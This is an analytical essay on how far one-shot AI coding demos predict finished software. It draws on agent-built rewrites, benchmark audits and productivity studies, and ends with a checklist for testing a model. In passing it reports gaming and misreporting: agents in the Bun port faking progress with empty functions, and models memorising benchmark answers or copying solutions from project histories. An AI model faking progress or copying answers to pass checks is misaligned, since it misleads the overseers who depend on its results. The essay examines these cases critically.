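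Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had one engineer rebuild the web framework Next.js in about a week, for roughly $1,100. According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, the result covered 94% of the original's programming interface and was already running a government website. Cloudflare named four preconditions, beginning with a well-specified target, and said the approach would not have worked nearly as well if any one had been missing.

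All of these projects had something to copy, a way to check the copy, and a person who knew the subject. Nobody ran the same project without one of the three, so their success doesn't show how much each contributed. The models also improved during the year. Cursor built its browser and Carlini built his compiler with models available in January and February, while Sumner used an early version of a much stronger model in May. The compiler may have fallen short of a product because Claude Opus 4.6 was too weak, and a later model given the same tests might complete it.

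Carlini and Sumner provide better evidence that the checks matter. Both describe agents going wrong until somebody improved the checks. Near the end of the compiler project, the agents frequently broke old features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic tests that blocked such changes. In both projects the agents could run the tests any number of times, whereas the agents in *SlopCodeBench*, where strict scores have stayed low, never saw the tests or their results. This may explain some of the difference between the benchmark results and these impressive rewrites.

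Tests and a reference program don't catch every bug in a rewrite, whether people or agents write it. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has moved its basic commands to Rust using a project that is older than today's coding agents. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that an outside audit found 113 issues in that code. They were logic errors, not the memory bugs that Rust is good at preventing. Because of one of them, a typo in the command to stop a single program could stop every program the user was running. A copy that agents make in 11 days should be expected to need an audit too, since a human team's copy of well-known programs needed one after years of work.

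The four cases show that projects like these can succeed, but they are weak evidence of how often, because we don't know how many companies tried a large rewrite and quietly gave up. According to a Hacker News participant, Sumner wrote early in the port that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". If that had happened, he might have published a short note or nothing at all.

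### The document editor

The essay *I paid $170 and all I got was this stupid demo*, published on marble.onl, argues that these successes differ from other software because a compiler or a browser comes with a specification, while a document editor needs judgement.

Suppose two people are working on the same document, and one deletes a paragraph while the other is correcting a date in it. The editing software could delete the paragraph and lose the correction, restore the paragraph, or ask someone to choose. Each option would suit some users and annoy others. Once a designer has chosen one, an agent can implement it and a test can check the implementation. But testing can't show whether the designer chose well, and there is no reference program to compare against, as there is with GCC for a C compiler. An editor involves hundreds of such choices, and many of them interact.

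Engineer's Codex similarly argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as the specification. Someone building new software has to decide how the interface should feel and whether a given function is needed, often by trial and error. The newsletter adds that agents doing a rewrite tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Bun's 19 regressions were largely of this kind.

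The argument is persuasive about the amount of judgement involved, but the two categories overlap. A compiler also needs judgement, because the C standard does not specify how clear an error message should be or how the compiler should be organised internally, and Carlini found the agents' Rust code well below what an expert would write. An editor has many requirements that a test can check, such as not losing text and restoring what was there before when the user undoes a change.

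A product's design can also become more settled over time. Proof, the document editor that Every used for its *Senior Engineer Benchmark*, was a new product with an open design when it launched. By the time Claude Fable 5 rebuilt it about as well as the human engineers, Every had learned from real use what had gone wrong, and people had already made many of the design judgements.

The demo's $170 cost matters too, because Bun's port cost nearly a thousand times as much, before counting Sumner's time. Budget also seems to partly explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.7's results on *ProgramBench* and its rebuild of gotree. The demo is therefore poor evidence of how good a document editor agents could build if somebody spent $165,000 and supervised them closely. It may still be a fair guide to what most customers would get, since few will spend that much.

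### Is there a growing chasm?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if somebody can reliably check the result, such as porting a program when the new version must pass the old one's tests. Designing a good document editor is much more open-ended.

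The four large projects are consistent with a gap between AI's abilities on verifiable and open-ended work, since the two that became products were also the two with the most exact reference to copy. But they can't show that the gap is growing, because they provide evidence only about verifiable work. Somebody would also have to measure progress on open-ended work over the same months. That is difficult, because if people can't agree on which editor is better, they will also find it hard to notice that this year's models design better editors than last year's. Part of the apparent gap could therefore come from progress on verifiable work being easier to measure.

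There are still reasons to expect models to do better on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of verifiable tasks, because a program can check the answers. An agent can also use the same kind of check while it works, as Sumner's agent did for 11 days, repairing failing tests until the suite passed. Open-ended tasks offer neither advantage, or only a weaker version of each that relies on human opinions and on models that imitate them.

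A task can be called "verifiable" even if the agent can't do the verifying. A customer may be able to check every hidden requirement, but that doesn't help the agent, just as the held-out cases in *AgentSWE* didn't. To predict whether an agent will finish a product, it is more useful to ask what the agent can check for itself than whether a check exists.

### Writing a specification for the agents

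A defender of AI coding can accept all of this and reply that agents may still be able to do much of the work companies pay for, even if they are reliable only where a specification exists. Companies spend a great deal on replacing old systems, connecting programs that have published interfaces, and following written rules about tax or payments. Engineer's Codex lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord as well as the two described above. At Shopify, a core team of six engineers rebuilt the Shop app in 12 weeks.

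The defender can also reply that agents can help people write a specification where none exists. Sumner's porting guide is a small example. It came out of a three-hour discussion between him and Claude, and dozens of agents then worked from it. Someone who requests a task board in one line could go through the same process. An agent could ask whether several people will share the board, propose the twenty requirements, point out that the undo rule conflicts with the limit on cards, and write a test for each decision. A customer who would never have written that document might be willing to correct it.

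Some programmers think that writing the whole specification first gets the order wrong. A commenter on Hacker News, replying to the idea that an agent could just implement an 835-page specification, objects that such documents "co-evolve with the code". People learn what they want by using early versions, so a specification written entirely beforehand would leave out what they had yet to learn. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* makes the related argument that the code itself is the most faithful specification of a product, because it is the only thing that users and engineers deal with every day.

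This is a good objection to writing a specification once and handing it over, but a weaker one to using agents, because they can produce early versions quickly and with little effort. The same commenter grants that language models let developers go through the cycle of building and correcting faster. The short rounds of changes in *AI GameStore* worked this way. A customer might reject four task boards in an afternoon and have a much better idea of what the fifth should do. A one-shot demo can be valuable in this role even if it is weak evidence about the model, because its purpose is to give the customer something to disagree with.

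Agents can't easily provide an independent check on their own understanding. If an agent misreads what the customer wants, it may write the misreading into the specification, the code and the tests, and the code will pass, much as in some of the runs that Hamdi and colleagues studied. Bun's tests were so useful partly because people had built them up over years of use, before any of the new code existed. A specification that an agent writes shortly before the code deserves less trust until someone who knows the work has reviewed it.

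### What changes in the argument

These cases show that coding models can deliver large, working products, at least when they have a close reference, extensive tests and an expert in charge. The argument about demos doesn't depend on models being unable to do this.

These cases also weaken premise 4, the claim that the abilities behind a demo and a product are only loosely connected in models. After writing first versions, the agents that ported Bun cleared thousands of errors, made parts written by different agents work together, and caught faults in each other's changes that had compiled without errors. Models therefore have at least some of the abilities needed to turn a first version into a product. But the agents also needed human help. When they began to fake progress by writing empty functions, Sumner noticed and changed the rules. The cases also don't compare models, so they can't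 show whether the model with the best one-shot game would also have produced the best port.

Premises 1 and 2 still hold. Neither Sumner nor Carlini treated one impressive result as proof of a finished product, and Sumner's team kept working on Bun for weeks after it had passed every test. The selection of successes described in premise 5 affects large projects as well as small games, although each large project provides much more information.

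Bun and the Copilot runtime mainly change how capable a viewer should expect a model to be at building finished software before seeing a demo. They justify a much higher estimate for software that has a reference and good tests. The viewer is right to be far more confident than before, but most of that confidence comes from the delivered systems and little from the demo. The estimate should rise less for a new kind of document editor, which resembles those systems much less.

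## Whether demos have predicted later products

People may use a one-shot demo to judge what a model can do today or to predict what models will do in a few years. A lucky success can be poor evidence that the current model is reliable and still be good evidence that reliable models are coming.

### From a lucky success to a dependable one

Suppose that, on some task, reliable models succeed on 95% of tries, promising ones on 20% and hopeless ones on 0.5% (all invented figures). Somebody runs the prompt ten times and posts the best result. A reliable model will almost certainly produce a working demo, a promising one will 89% of the time, and a hopeless one 5% of the time. The demo barely helps a viewer tell a reliable model from a promising one, because the reliable model is only 1.1 times as likely to produce it. It is much better evidence that a model is promising rather than hopeless,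 because a promising model is about 18 times as likely to produce it.

Developers can often turn a promising model into a reliable one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This fails if the model never succeeds, but one success in five is plenty. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises a 2026 interview in which Karpathy said the main guide to what AI will automate next is whether the results can be checked.

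A demo can be a reasonable forecast of the ability it shows. It is a weaker forecast of a finished product, which needs abilities the demo didn't use, and it doesn't show when that product might be ready.

### Three famous coding demos

In July 2020, Sharif Shameem, co-founder of Debuild, posted a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to build web pages from descriptions. Business Insider reports that he typed "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons". The tool wrote the code and displayed the page. A little later, according to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, he got it to produce small working apps. MIT Technology Review headlined its article on GPT-3 that July *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*.

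By February 2025, Karpathy was working on a whole app by describing changes aloud and accepting all the code without reading it. In a post that Willison reproduces, he wrote that "it mostly works" and that this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Models can now do much more work from one request. In 2026, Willison asked Claude's phone app for a 3D game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked on it for three hours.

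OpenAI's own demo of GPT-4 in March 2023 started from a drawing. Greg Brockman, the company's president, photographed a notebook page on which he had sketched a joke website, and the model returned a working page with buttons for the punchlines. Ordinary ChatGPT users couldn't upload pictures until that autumn. It is hard to say when the ability became dependable, but a latest plausible date is March 2026. By then, all the apps that the five best models built for *Vibe Code Bench* at least started, and those apps were far more complicated than a page of jokes. (They came from written descriptions, so they don't test how well a model reads a sketch.)

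For some uses, the model no longer has to write a page. Karpathy said in a 2026 interview that he could give Gemini a photograph of a menu and ask it to draw the dishes onto the picture. His app MenuGen did the same job, and he concluded that the app "shouldn't exist".

Cognition presented Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer, with videos of it planning and completing whole jobs. Answer.AI, a research lab, then used it for about a month and published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* in January 2025. Devin completed three of 20 tasks and failed 14, and the other three were inconclusive. One success was moving data from a Notion database into Google Sheets. In one failure, the testers asked for a setup that the hosting service Railway doesn't support, and Devin spent more than a day attempting it and invented features that Railway didn't have.

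The testers also couldn't predict which tasks would succeed. Some failed even though they closely resembled earlier successes. We would expect this from premise 4, since a programmer who can do one of two similar jobs can usually do the other.

Cognition's published benchmark score was a better guide to Devin than its videos, and would have given a buyer roughly the right expectation. At launch, Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of issues from SWE-bench, the collection of real open-source problems from which SWE-bench Verified comes. Answer.AI's three successes in 20 tasks make 15%. The match is partly luck, because the tasks differed and a result from only 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

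Developers now routinely hand a task to an agent and get back a pull request. GitHub released an agent that works this way in May 2025. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, counted 694,407 of its pull requests and traced nearly all of them to 109,746 people. The count doesn't show how many of these proposed changes the projects accepted. On the demanding changes in *Senior SWE-Bench*, most of the leading model's attempts work, but many of the working ones fail a quality check. Agents can now often do what Devin's launch videos show, but not reliably enough for a team to skip the review.

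| Demo | Shown in | Ability | Roughly dependable from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 page layout | July 2020 | simple page from a description | early 2025 | 4½ years |
| GPT-4 sketch | March 2023 | small working page from a drawing | March 2026 at the latest | up to 3 years |
| Devin | March 2024 | delegated programming job | December 2025, with review | 21 months |

The last two columns are judgements, and someone with a stricter idea of "dependable" would choose later dates. The delays shrink because the three abilities all matured within about a year of each other, as models improved at many things together, so the most recent demo had the shortest wait. The trend is therefore not a good reason to expect the next delay to last only a few months.

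These demos are also famous partly because later products could do what they showed. Nobody keeps a list of the coding demos from 2020 that no later product matched, so we can't tell from three successes how often a demo predicts a product.

### Why software may move faster than cars

Waymo took six or seven years to get from Karpathy's perfect ride to a paid driverless service open to the public. The delay is much longer if we count from 1986, when Karpathy told Patel a Carnegie Mellon University truck was driving itself on roads. Many companies with impressive demos never reached a product. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Apple closed its car project, and General Motors stopped funding the Cruise robotaxi service in December 2024.

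Software has some advantages over self-driving cars. An agent can rerun a test suite after every change, while a car company has to drive or simulate miles and can't be sure the simulation is right. A software team can release a fix within hours. If a task board loses a card, the user is annoyed but nobody is hurt. Developers can therefore release software that works 95% of the time and improve it while people use it.

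Part of the difference comes from the standard we apply. We counted Waymo's service as a product only once it had no driver, but the agent's dates in the table are for work that a person may still check. By that standard, self-driving also arrived much earlier, since cars drove themselves for years with a supervisor behind the wheel.

The advantages also shrink as mistakes become more harmful. Easy testing only helps with faults that somebody thought to test for. In MenuGen, Karpathy's agent matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address instead of giving each customer a permanent identifier. This worked until someone used one address to log in and another to pay. A developer testing the app with a single address would never notice the problem. For software that holds other people's money or medical records, the last part of the work may go as slowly as it did for cars.

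### Karpathy before and after December 2025

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that he was "very unimpressed by demos". He considered demos prepared for him the worst kind, and ones he could try himself a bit better. Four months later, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that programming had changed abruptly and that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". He also wrote that the newer models could power through long tasks.

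In the later interview, he described how this happened. He kept asking for more, the results kept coming out fine, and he could no longer remember when he had last corrected the agent. But he also said the code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" because it was bloated, brittle and full of copied passages. In his words, "it works, but it's just really gross". He was baffled that a model able to restructure a hundred thousand lines of code would also advise him to walk to a car wash.

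Karpathy changed his mind about the agents for reasons consistent with what he had said about demos. He was persuaded by weeks of his own work, in which he set the tasks and dealt with the results. The ten-year estimate he gave Patel concerned an agent comparable to an employee, so working coding agents don't refute it. But his earlier view did not prepare anyone for how fast coding agents would improve. A listener who heard "march of nines" in October and expected years of slow progress in coding would have been out of date by the new year.

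Other programmers describe the same shift, with slightly different dates. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, puts it in November 2025. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits that month's releases, above all Claude Opus 4.5, and describes the end of almost four decades of writing code by hand. Sapunov (2026), in *Nobody here writes code by hand any more*, describes a whole company that has stopped writing code by hand.

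These accounts come from enthusiasts, but they have some independent support. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The increase in their output levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Newcomers can't explain the rise, because the study followed the same developers throughout.

### More code and slightly more releases

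If agents now work, there should be more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), is the largest attempt so far to test this. It combines the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of which AI tools each developer used.

The economists compared each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many people in 2025 were using AI privately, which would have made the comparison less clear. They then measured how much each developer's weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to before. The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that a developer supervises; and agents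 that work alone and return a pull request.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits (saved changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

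A developer who uses all three kinds of tool writes about 17 times as many lines as before but publishes only 1.3 times as many releases. A burst of enthusiasm that coincided with a new tool is unlikely to explain the whole increase in commits. When the economists applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool, they found a long-run increase of 23%.

Their explanation is that the weakest step in production limits the whole process. Suppose an agent writes ten features for the task board each week, but the only reviewer can check three. Doubling the agent's speed would not increase the number of reviewed features until reviewing gets faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study that followed one company's developers for 28 months, describes the same bottleneck in its title.

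Demirer and colleagues express this as a formula. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how much a stage depends on the material it receives, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more material can replace human effort. The values *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best, which gives *ρ* = −3. With *σ* this low, extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

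With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Applied to all five steps, from lines of code to releases, the formula gives an increase in releases of about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also have helped with some of the later work. This gives some support to the view that the gap will close. But the model is very simple, with two numbers fitted to five results from a 2022 tool, and the economists call the exercise suggestive.

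The headline figures also need careful interpretation. The 180% is an average of developers' individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although their combined output has risen by only 11%. The release figure leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. It also leaves out anyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adopting the tool, a group that may include the beginners whom AI helps most. A team that publishes once a month may also put twice as much into each release without changing the count.

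The study's data also end in March 2026, before most of the progress on whole programs and web apps, and the developers in it had adopted their tools by December 2025. The study is good evidence that more code did not bring proportionally more releases in that period, but it doesn't show whether the agents of late 2026 face the same bottleneck. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

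### The missing flood of apps

In September 2025, the programmer Mike Judge argued in an essay called *Where's the Shovelware?* that if AI made programmers so productive, there should be a surge of new software, much of it bad. He looked at counts of new apps, games and websites and found no such increase. In March 2026, a participant in a Hacker News discussion asked where all the vibe-coded products with millions of users were.

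New releases on Apple's App Store have since risen sharply. Demirer and colleagues report between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in spring 2026. Monthly releases on Google Play fell for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, shows no acceleration.

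So the argument from missing apps was out of date within months. But a weaker version still holds, because people don't seem to use more new software than before. In all three stores, the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

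The economists infer that the additional apps mostly fail to reach people, and even rule out that they suit small groups of users better. This is a stronger conclusion than the shares support. The share of iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, more apps reached ten ratings than before. A growing number of small apps may be finding small audiences, even while total use stays the same.

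Use may also be low because the extra apps are unfinished, in which case the gap between demo and product explains the figures, or because they work well but go unnoticed, since people have no more time to try apps than before. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't distinguish between these explanations. App store data also leaves out programs that companies build for their own staff, or a task board that someone makes for one household. Both are finished products if they satisfy the people who depend on them.

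### One hour for the prototype and 99 for the rest

daily.dev's *The 100 hour gap between a vibecoded prototype and a working product* summarises a product manager's essay about building Cryptosaurus, a mini app for the social network Farcaster that generates images and lets users record them on a blockchain as collectables. The product manager had a working prototype after an hour, but the finished app took 100 hours.

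The builder spent the other 99 hours reworking the interface many times, getting the image generator to produce good pictures, setting up servers, and securing the code that handled the collectables. Some problems appeared only at launch. Every blockchain transaction from an account carries a serial number, and when many users arrived together, some transactions got the same number and failed. One person trying the prototype would be unlikely to cause this. The builder still turned the prototype into a finished product in about two and a half working weeks, and the app got more than 1,000 installs in its first week and reached the top three in Farcaster's store.

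The ratio of 99 to one may be so high because AI made the prototype so quick. In the Hacker News discussion of the essay, an engineer with almost 20 years in finance and cryptocurrency estimated that AI makes a first version ten times faster and the later checking two to three times faster. By those estimates, Cryptosaurus would have taken ten hours to prototype without AI and about 250 more to finish. AI would have cut the whole project from about 260 hours to 100, while raising the ratio of later work to prototype work from about 25 to one to 99 to one. The gap between demo and product can therefore look wider each year even as products take less time to finish.

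This is one project by one person, who says engineering experience is still valuable for unusual cases. The engineer's multipliers are guesses, and models have improved since March.

### Two ways to be wrong

Going by Answer.AI's results, anyone who took Devin's launch videos in 2024 to show a finished product, and gave it real work, would have lost time on most of it. Answer.AI's trial was sound, but it measured only one agent. A reader who concluded from it in January 2025 that such agents in general were a fad would have been wrong within the year.

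The two mistakes can reinforce each other. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion argued that exaggerated claims about AI lead people to assume it offers no benefit at all, and so to miss real progress.

Trusting a demo too much causes harm when people start using the software, and the harm can be severe if the software holds their data. Dismissing a demo does little harm at first, because waiting a few months for a better model is often sensible, but the harm grows with every month that the person doesn't check again. A company that decided in early 2025 that agents couldn't do its maintenance, and never repeated the test, would by now be paying people to do work that agents could share.

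Old evidence can also understate what current models can do. The GPT-3 layout demo made the models of 2020 look better than they were, but it would make today's look worse than they are. Answer.AI's success rate of three in 20 was a fair estimate when it was published and is far too low now. For a viewer in late 2026, the date of a piece of evidence therefore matters nearly as much as its quality, and an old failure deserves at least as much suspicion as a new success.

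## How to turn a demo into useful evidence

Suppose a model has produced a task board from one request, and a manager wants to know whether it could build the board her company needs. Forty employees would depend on that board, and clients would log in too, but no client may see another's cards. She can usually get access to the model and test it herself instead of judging from the demo.

### Eight checks on one task board

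The table lists eight checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort, and the rival explanation each one tests. "Capable" again means able to finish the product, and the starting estimate is the 20% from the spaceship example. All the percentages are invented. Each pair of pass rates describes models that have already passed every earlier check, so the results can be multiplied.

| Check | Rival explanation | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
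|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how many tries there were | The demo is the best of many | 95% | 60% | 28% | 20% (best of ten) |
| Repeat the request four times | The success was luck | 85% | 55% | 38% | 12% |
| Change the familiar parts | The model recalled a known app | 90% | 60% | 48% | 13% |
| Write a specification and keep the tests hidden | The request was easy to satisfy | 75% | 30% | 70% | 25% |
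| Ask for three later changes | The design suits only the first version | 75% | 40% | 81% | 49% |
| Test restarts, simultaneous users and access | The faults lie off the happy path | 80% | 40% | 90% | 59% |
| Have an engineer review the code | The code passes for bad reasons | 80% | 50% | 93% | 77% |
| Put it into limited use | Nobody thought of the right test | 85% | 40% | 97% | 77% |

At the fourth check, for example, a capable model has a 75% chance of passing, compared with 30% for a model that isn't capable. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 2.5, from 0.92 to 2.3, which raises the estimate from 48% to 70%. Someone who starts at 60%, because models have already delivered large systems, reaches 93% after the fourth check and may reasonably skip some of the later ones.

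The manager should ask how many tries the demo took, what the person who made it typed, and whether they corrected anything along the way. If she gets no answer, she should assume that the demo was the best of many tries.

**Repeats.** She should run the new builds on her own computer, because an app may work only on the machine where the agent built it. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build a very similar app 90 times from one detailed specification. The app was a live board where a team moves and comments on cards. The most common fault was in packaging the app to run on a server, which failed at the first attempt in 44% of builds. Builds by the leading models cost about $1 to $8 each, so four repeats are cheap.

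A model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing in the setup changes. *AgentLens* ran one mid-range model five times on each of 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 11.5% of tasks switched between pass and fail when the researchers repeated an identical run.

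To test how much the model depends on familiar parts, the manager could ask for a board with seven stages in a ring, where a card returns to the start if nobody touches it for five days. The request has to describe these rules fully, and the model should also build an ordinary board from an equally long description for comparison.

**Hidden tests.** Next she writes a specification like the earlier twenty-line one and gives it to the model, but keeps her test cases to herself. The requirements must be in the request, or a failure may only mean that the model guessed differently from her. *AgentSWE* found that good results on examples the builder can see may be a poor guide to results on the rest.

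**Later changes.** She then asks for three features she had not mentioned before: cards with two owners, column names that each team can choose, and automatic archiving after 90 days. Two owners may live in different time zones, so the rule that overdue cards turn red in "the owner's time zone" becomes ambiguous. After each change she reruns all the old tests. *EvoWeb* (2026) uses the same method, with ten successive requests for each web application. Three requests are often enough to expose a bad design, but *SlopCodeBench* suggests that a strict pass on all three is hard to achieve.

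Testing restarts, simultaneous users and access control takes an afternoon and two browsers. She stops the server while it is saving a card, moves the same card from both browsers at once, and logs in as one client to open the address of another client's board. In Mehta's study, data failed to survive a restart in only one of the 90 builds, and live updates rarely failed either, so the faults people think of first are not always the most likely. But the specification explicitly asked for both features, and the grading did not cover access control or two people moving the same card.

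The engineer reviewing the code should concentrate on the parts that save data and decide who may see it, and on whether the agent's tests could fail if the code were wrong. A second model can help, but Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence is left if one model writes a change and another approves it. Bhati recommends matching the checks to the risk, so that a change to documentation needs much less checking than a change to payments.

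In a limited trial, ten employees use the board for a month, with daily backups and no client data. If they complete 1,000 typical sessions without losing a card, the true rate of loss is probably below 0.3%. The employees will also use the board in ways the tests didn't cover.

After a failure, the manager can continue the test by describing what went wrong, without suggesting a cause, and seeing whether the model repairs it. In Mehta's 90 builds, the one human evaluator found 100 faults at the first attempt, and the model fixed 89 of them after a single message of this kind. A quick repair should restore much of the lost confidence. But if the fault is in access control, she should not release the board until she knows why it occurred and whether there are others like it, no matter how capable the model seems.

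### What to write down

A result is hard to use if nobody knows what produced it. Here is a record for the task board, again with invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, release of December 1, high effort |
| Harness | name and version, with a browser tool added |
| Budget | 40 minutes, $6, 8 gigabytes of memory |
| Human help | one error message pasted back, no code edited |
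| Prompts | full text, including the project's instruction file |
| Failures | two of five builds: one did not start, one lost cards |

The effort setting alone can change the conclusion. In Mehta's main comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a faultless board on the first attempt in 5 of 18 builds at high effort and in 16 of 18 at extra-high effort. The higher setting cost between 9% and 29% more. Someone who tested only at high effort would have greatly underestimated how dependable the model can be.

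Prompts especially affect appearance. When Mehta added one paragraph asking for a premium, modern look, the boards' average rating for looks rose from 3.0 to 4.7 out of 5, but they worked no better and perhaps slightly worse. Moving cards failed at first in 11 of the 40 builds with a design prompt and in 5 of the 45 without one. Two demos that look very different may therefore come from the same model. The person making the demo may not know the full prompt, since Mehta found that Google's Antigravity agent adds instructions that users don't see.

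### How much the harness contributes

The position paper *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores are credited to the model even though the harness did some of the work. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored anywhere from 58.0% to 79.8% across nine harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The paper calls for leaderboards to require the versions of the model, harness, environment and test data, along with at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes.

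All six authors work at Tessl, which develops material to guide coding agents and so benefits if buyers think the things around a model matter. The paper also cites two of Tessl's own blog posts in support. The Terminal-Bench scores don't depend on Tessl, but many of the entries came from companies that were promoting their own harnesses and may have tuned them for the benchmark.

Liu and Han (2026) tested this more carefully in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and found a much smaller effect. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard repair tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in a minimal harness and 38 in a third. In February 2026, METR had similarly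 found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex clearly outperformed METR's own general-purpose harnesses.

But the choice of harness does matter with some models. In Liu and Han's tests, the harness OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led the minimal harness by 14 points with another. Costs differed between harnesses by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model very little room for its conversation history. A harness that shortened old results and intervened when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

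So the position paper is right that a score reflects both the model and the harness, but its 22-point range is a poor guide to how much a typical user would gain by switching harnesses. Epoch AI already reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of the two. The manager should test the model in the harness her developers will use, and repeat a run before attributing any difference to the harness.

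The computer used for a test can also affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model in the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited memory and processing power than under strict limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now uses Anthropic's method to set its limits on time, memory and processing power. Scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, draws on 60,000 runs and reports that a score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

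### Benchmarks have faulty tests too

A manager who thinks eight checks are too many might look up a benchmark score instead. A benchmark avoids some problems of demos because it uses tasks fixed in advance and counts the failures, but its tests can be wrong.

METR's maintainers judged AI changes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues that human engineers had already screened once for bad tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers, which found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests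 checked for features that the description left out.

The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, which is 59% of the 138 it examined but only 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a group chosen that way is bound to contain a larger share of tasks with impossible tests. The true share of faulty tasks in the benchmark could be higher than 16%, because the audit did not examine the other 362. The opposite fault, a test so weak that wrong solutions pass, would probably be found among those.

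OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Bad tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so you can't tell from a single percentage how much each affected it.

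OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, sound tasks can account for at most about 70 of those 80 points, so the rest must come from broken ones. Models could have passed some of these because the tests were weak, and others by copying. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' saved histories.

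The manager's own tests can have the same faults. A test that looks for a button labelled "Add card" will fail a good board that uses a plus sign instead. She should look at each failure before counting it, and run her tests on a board with deliberate bugs to see whether the tests catch them.

### Is one request unfair to the model?

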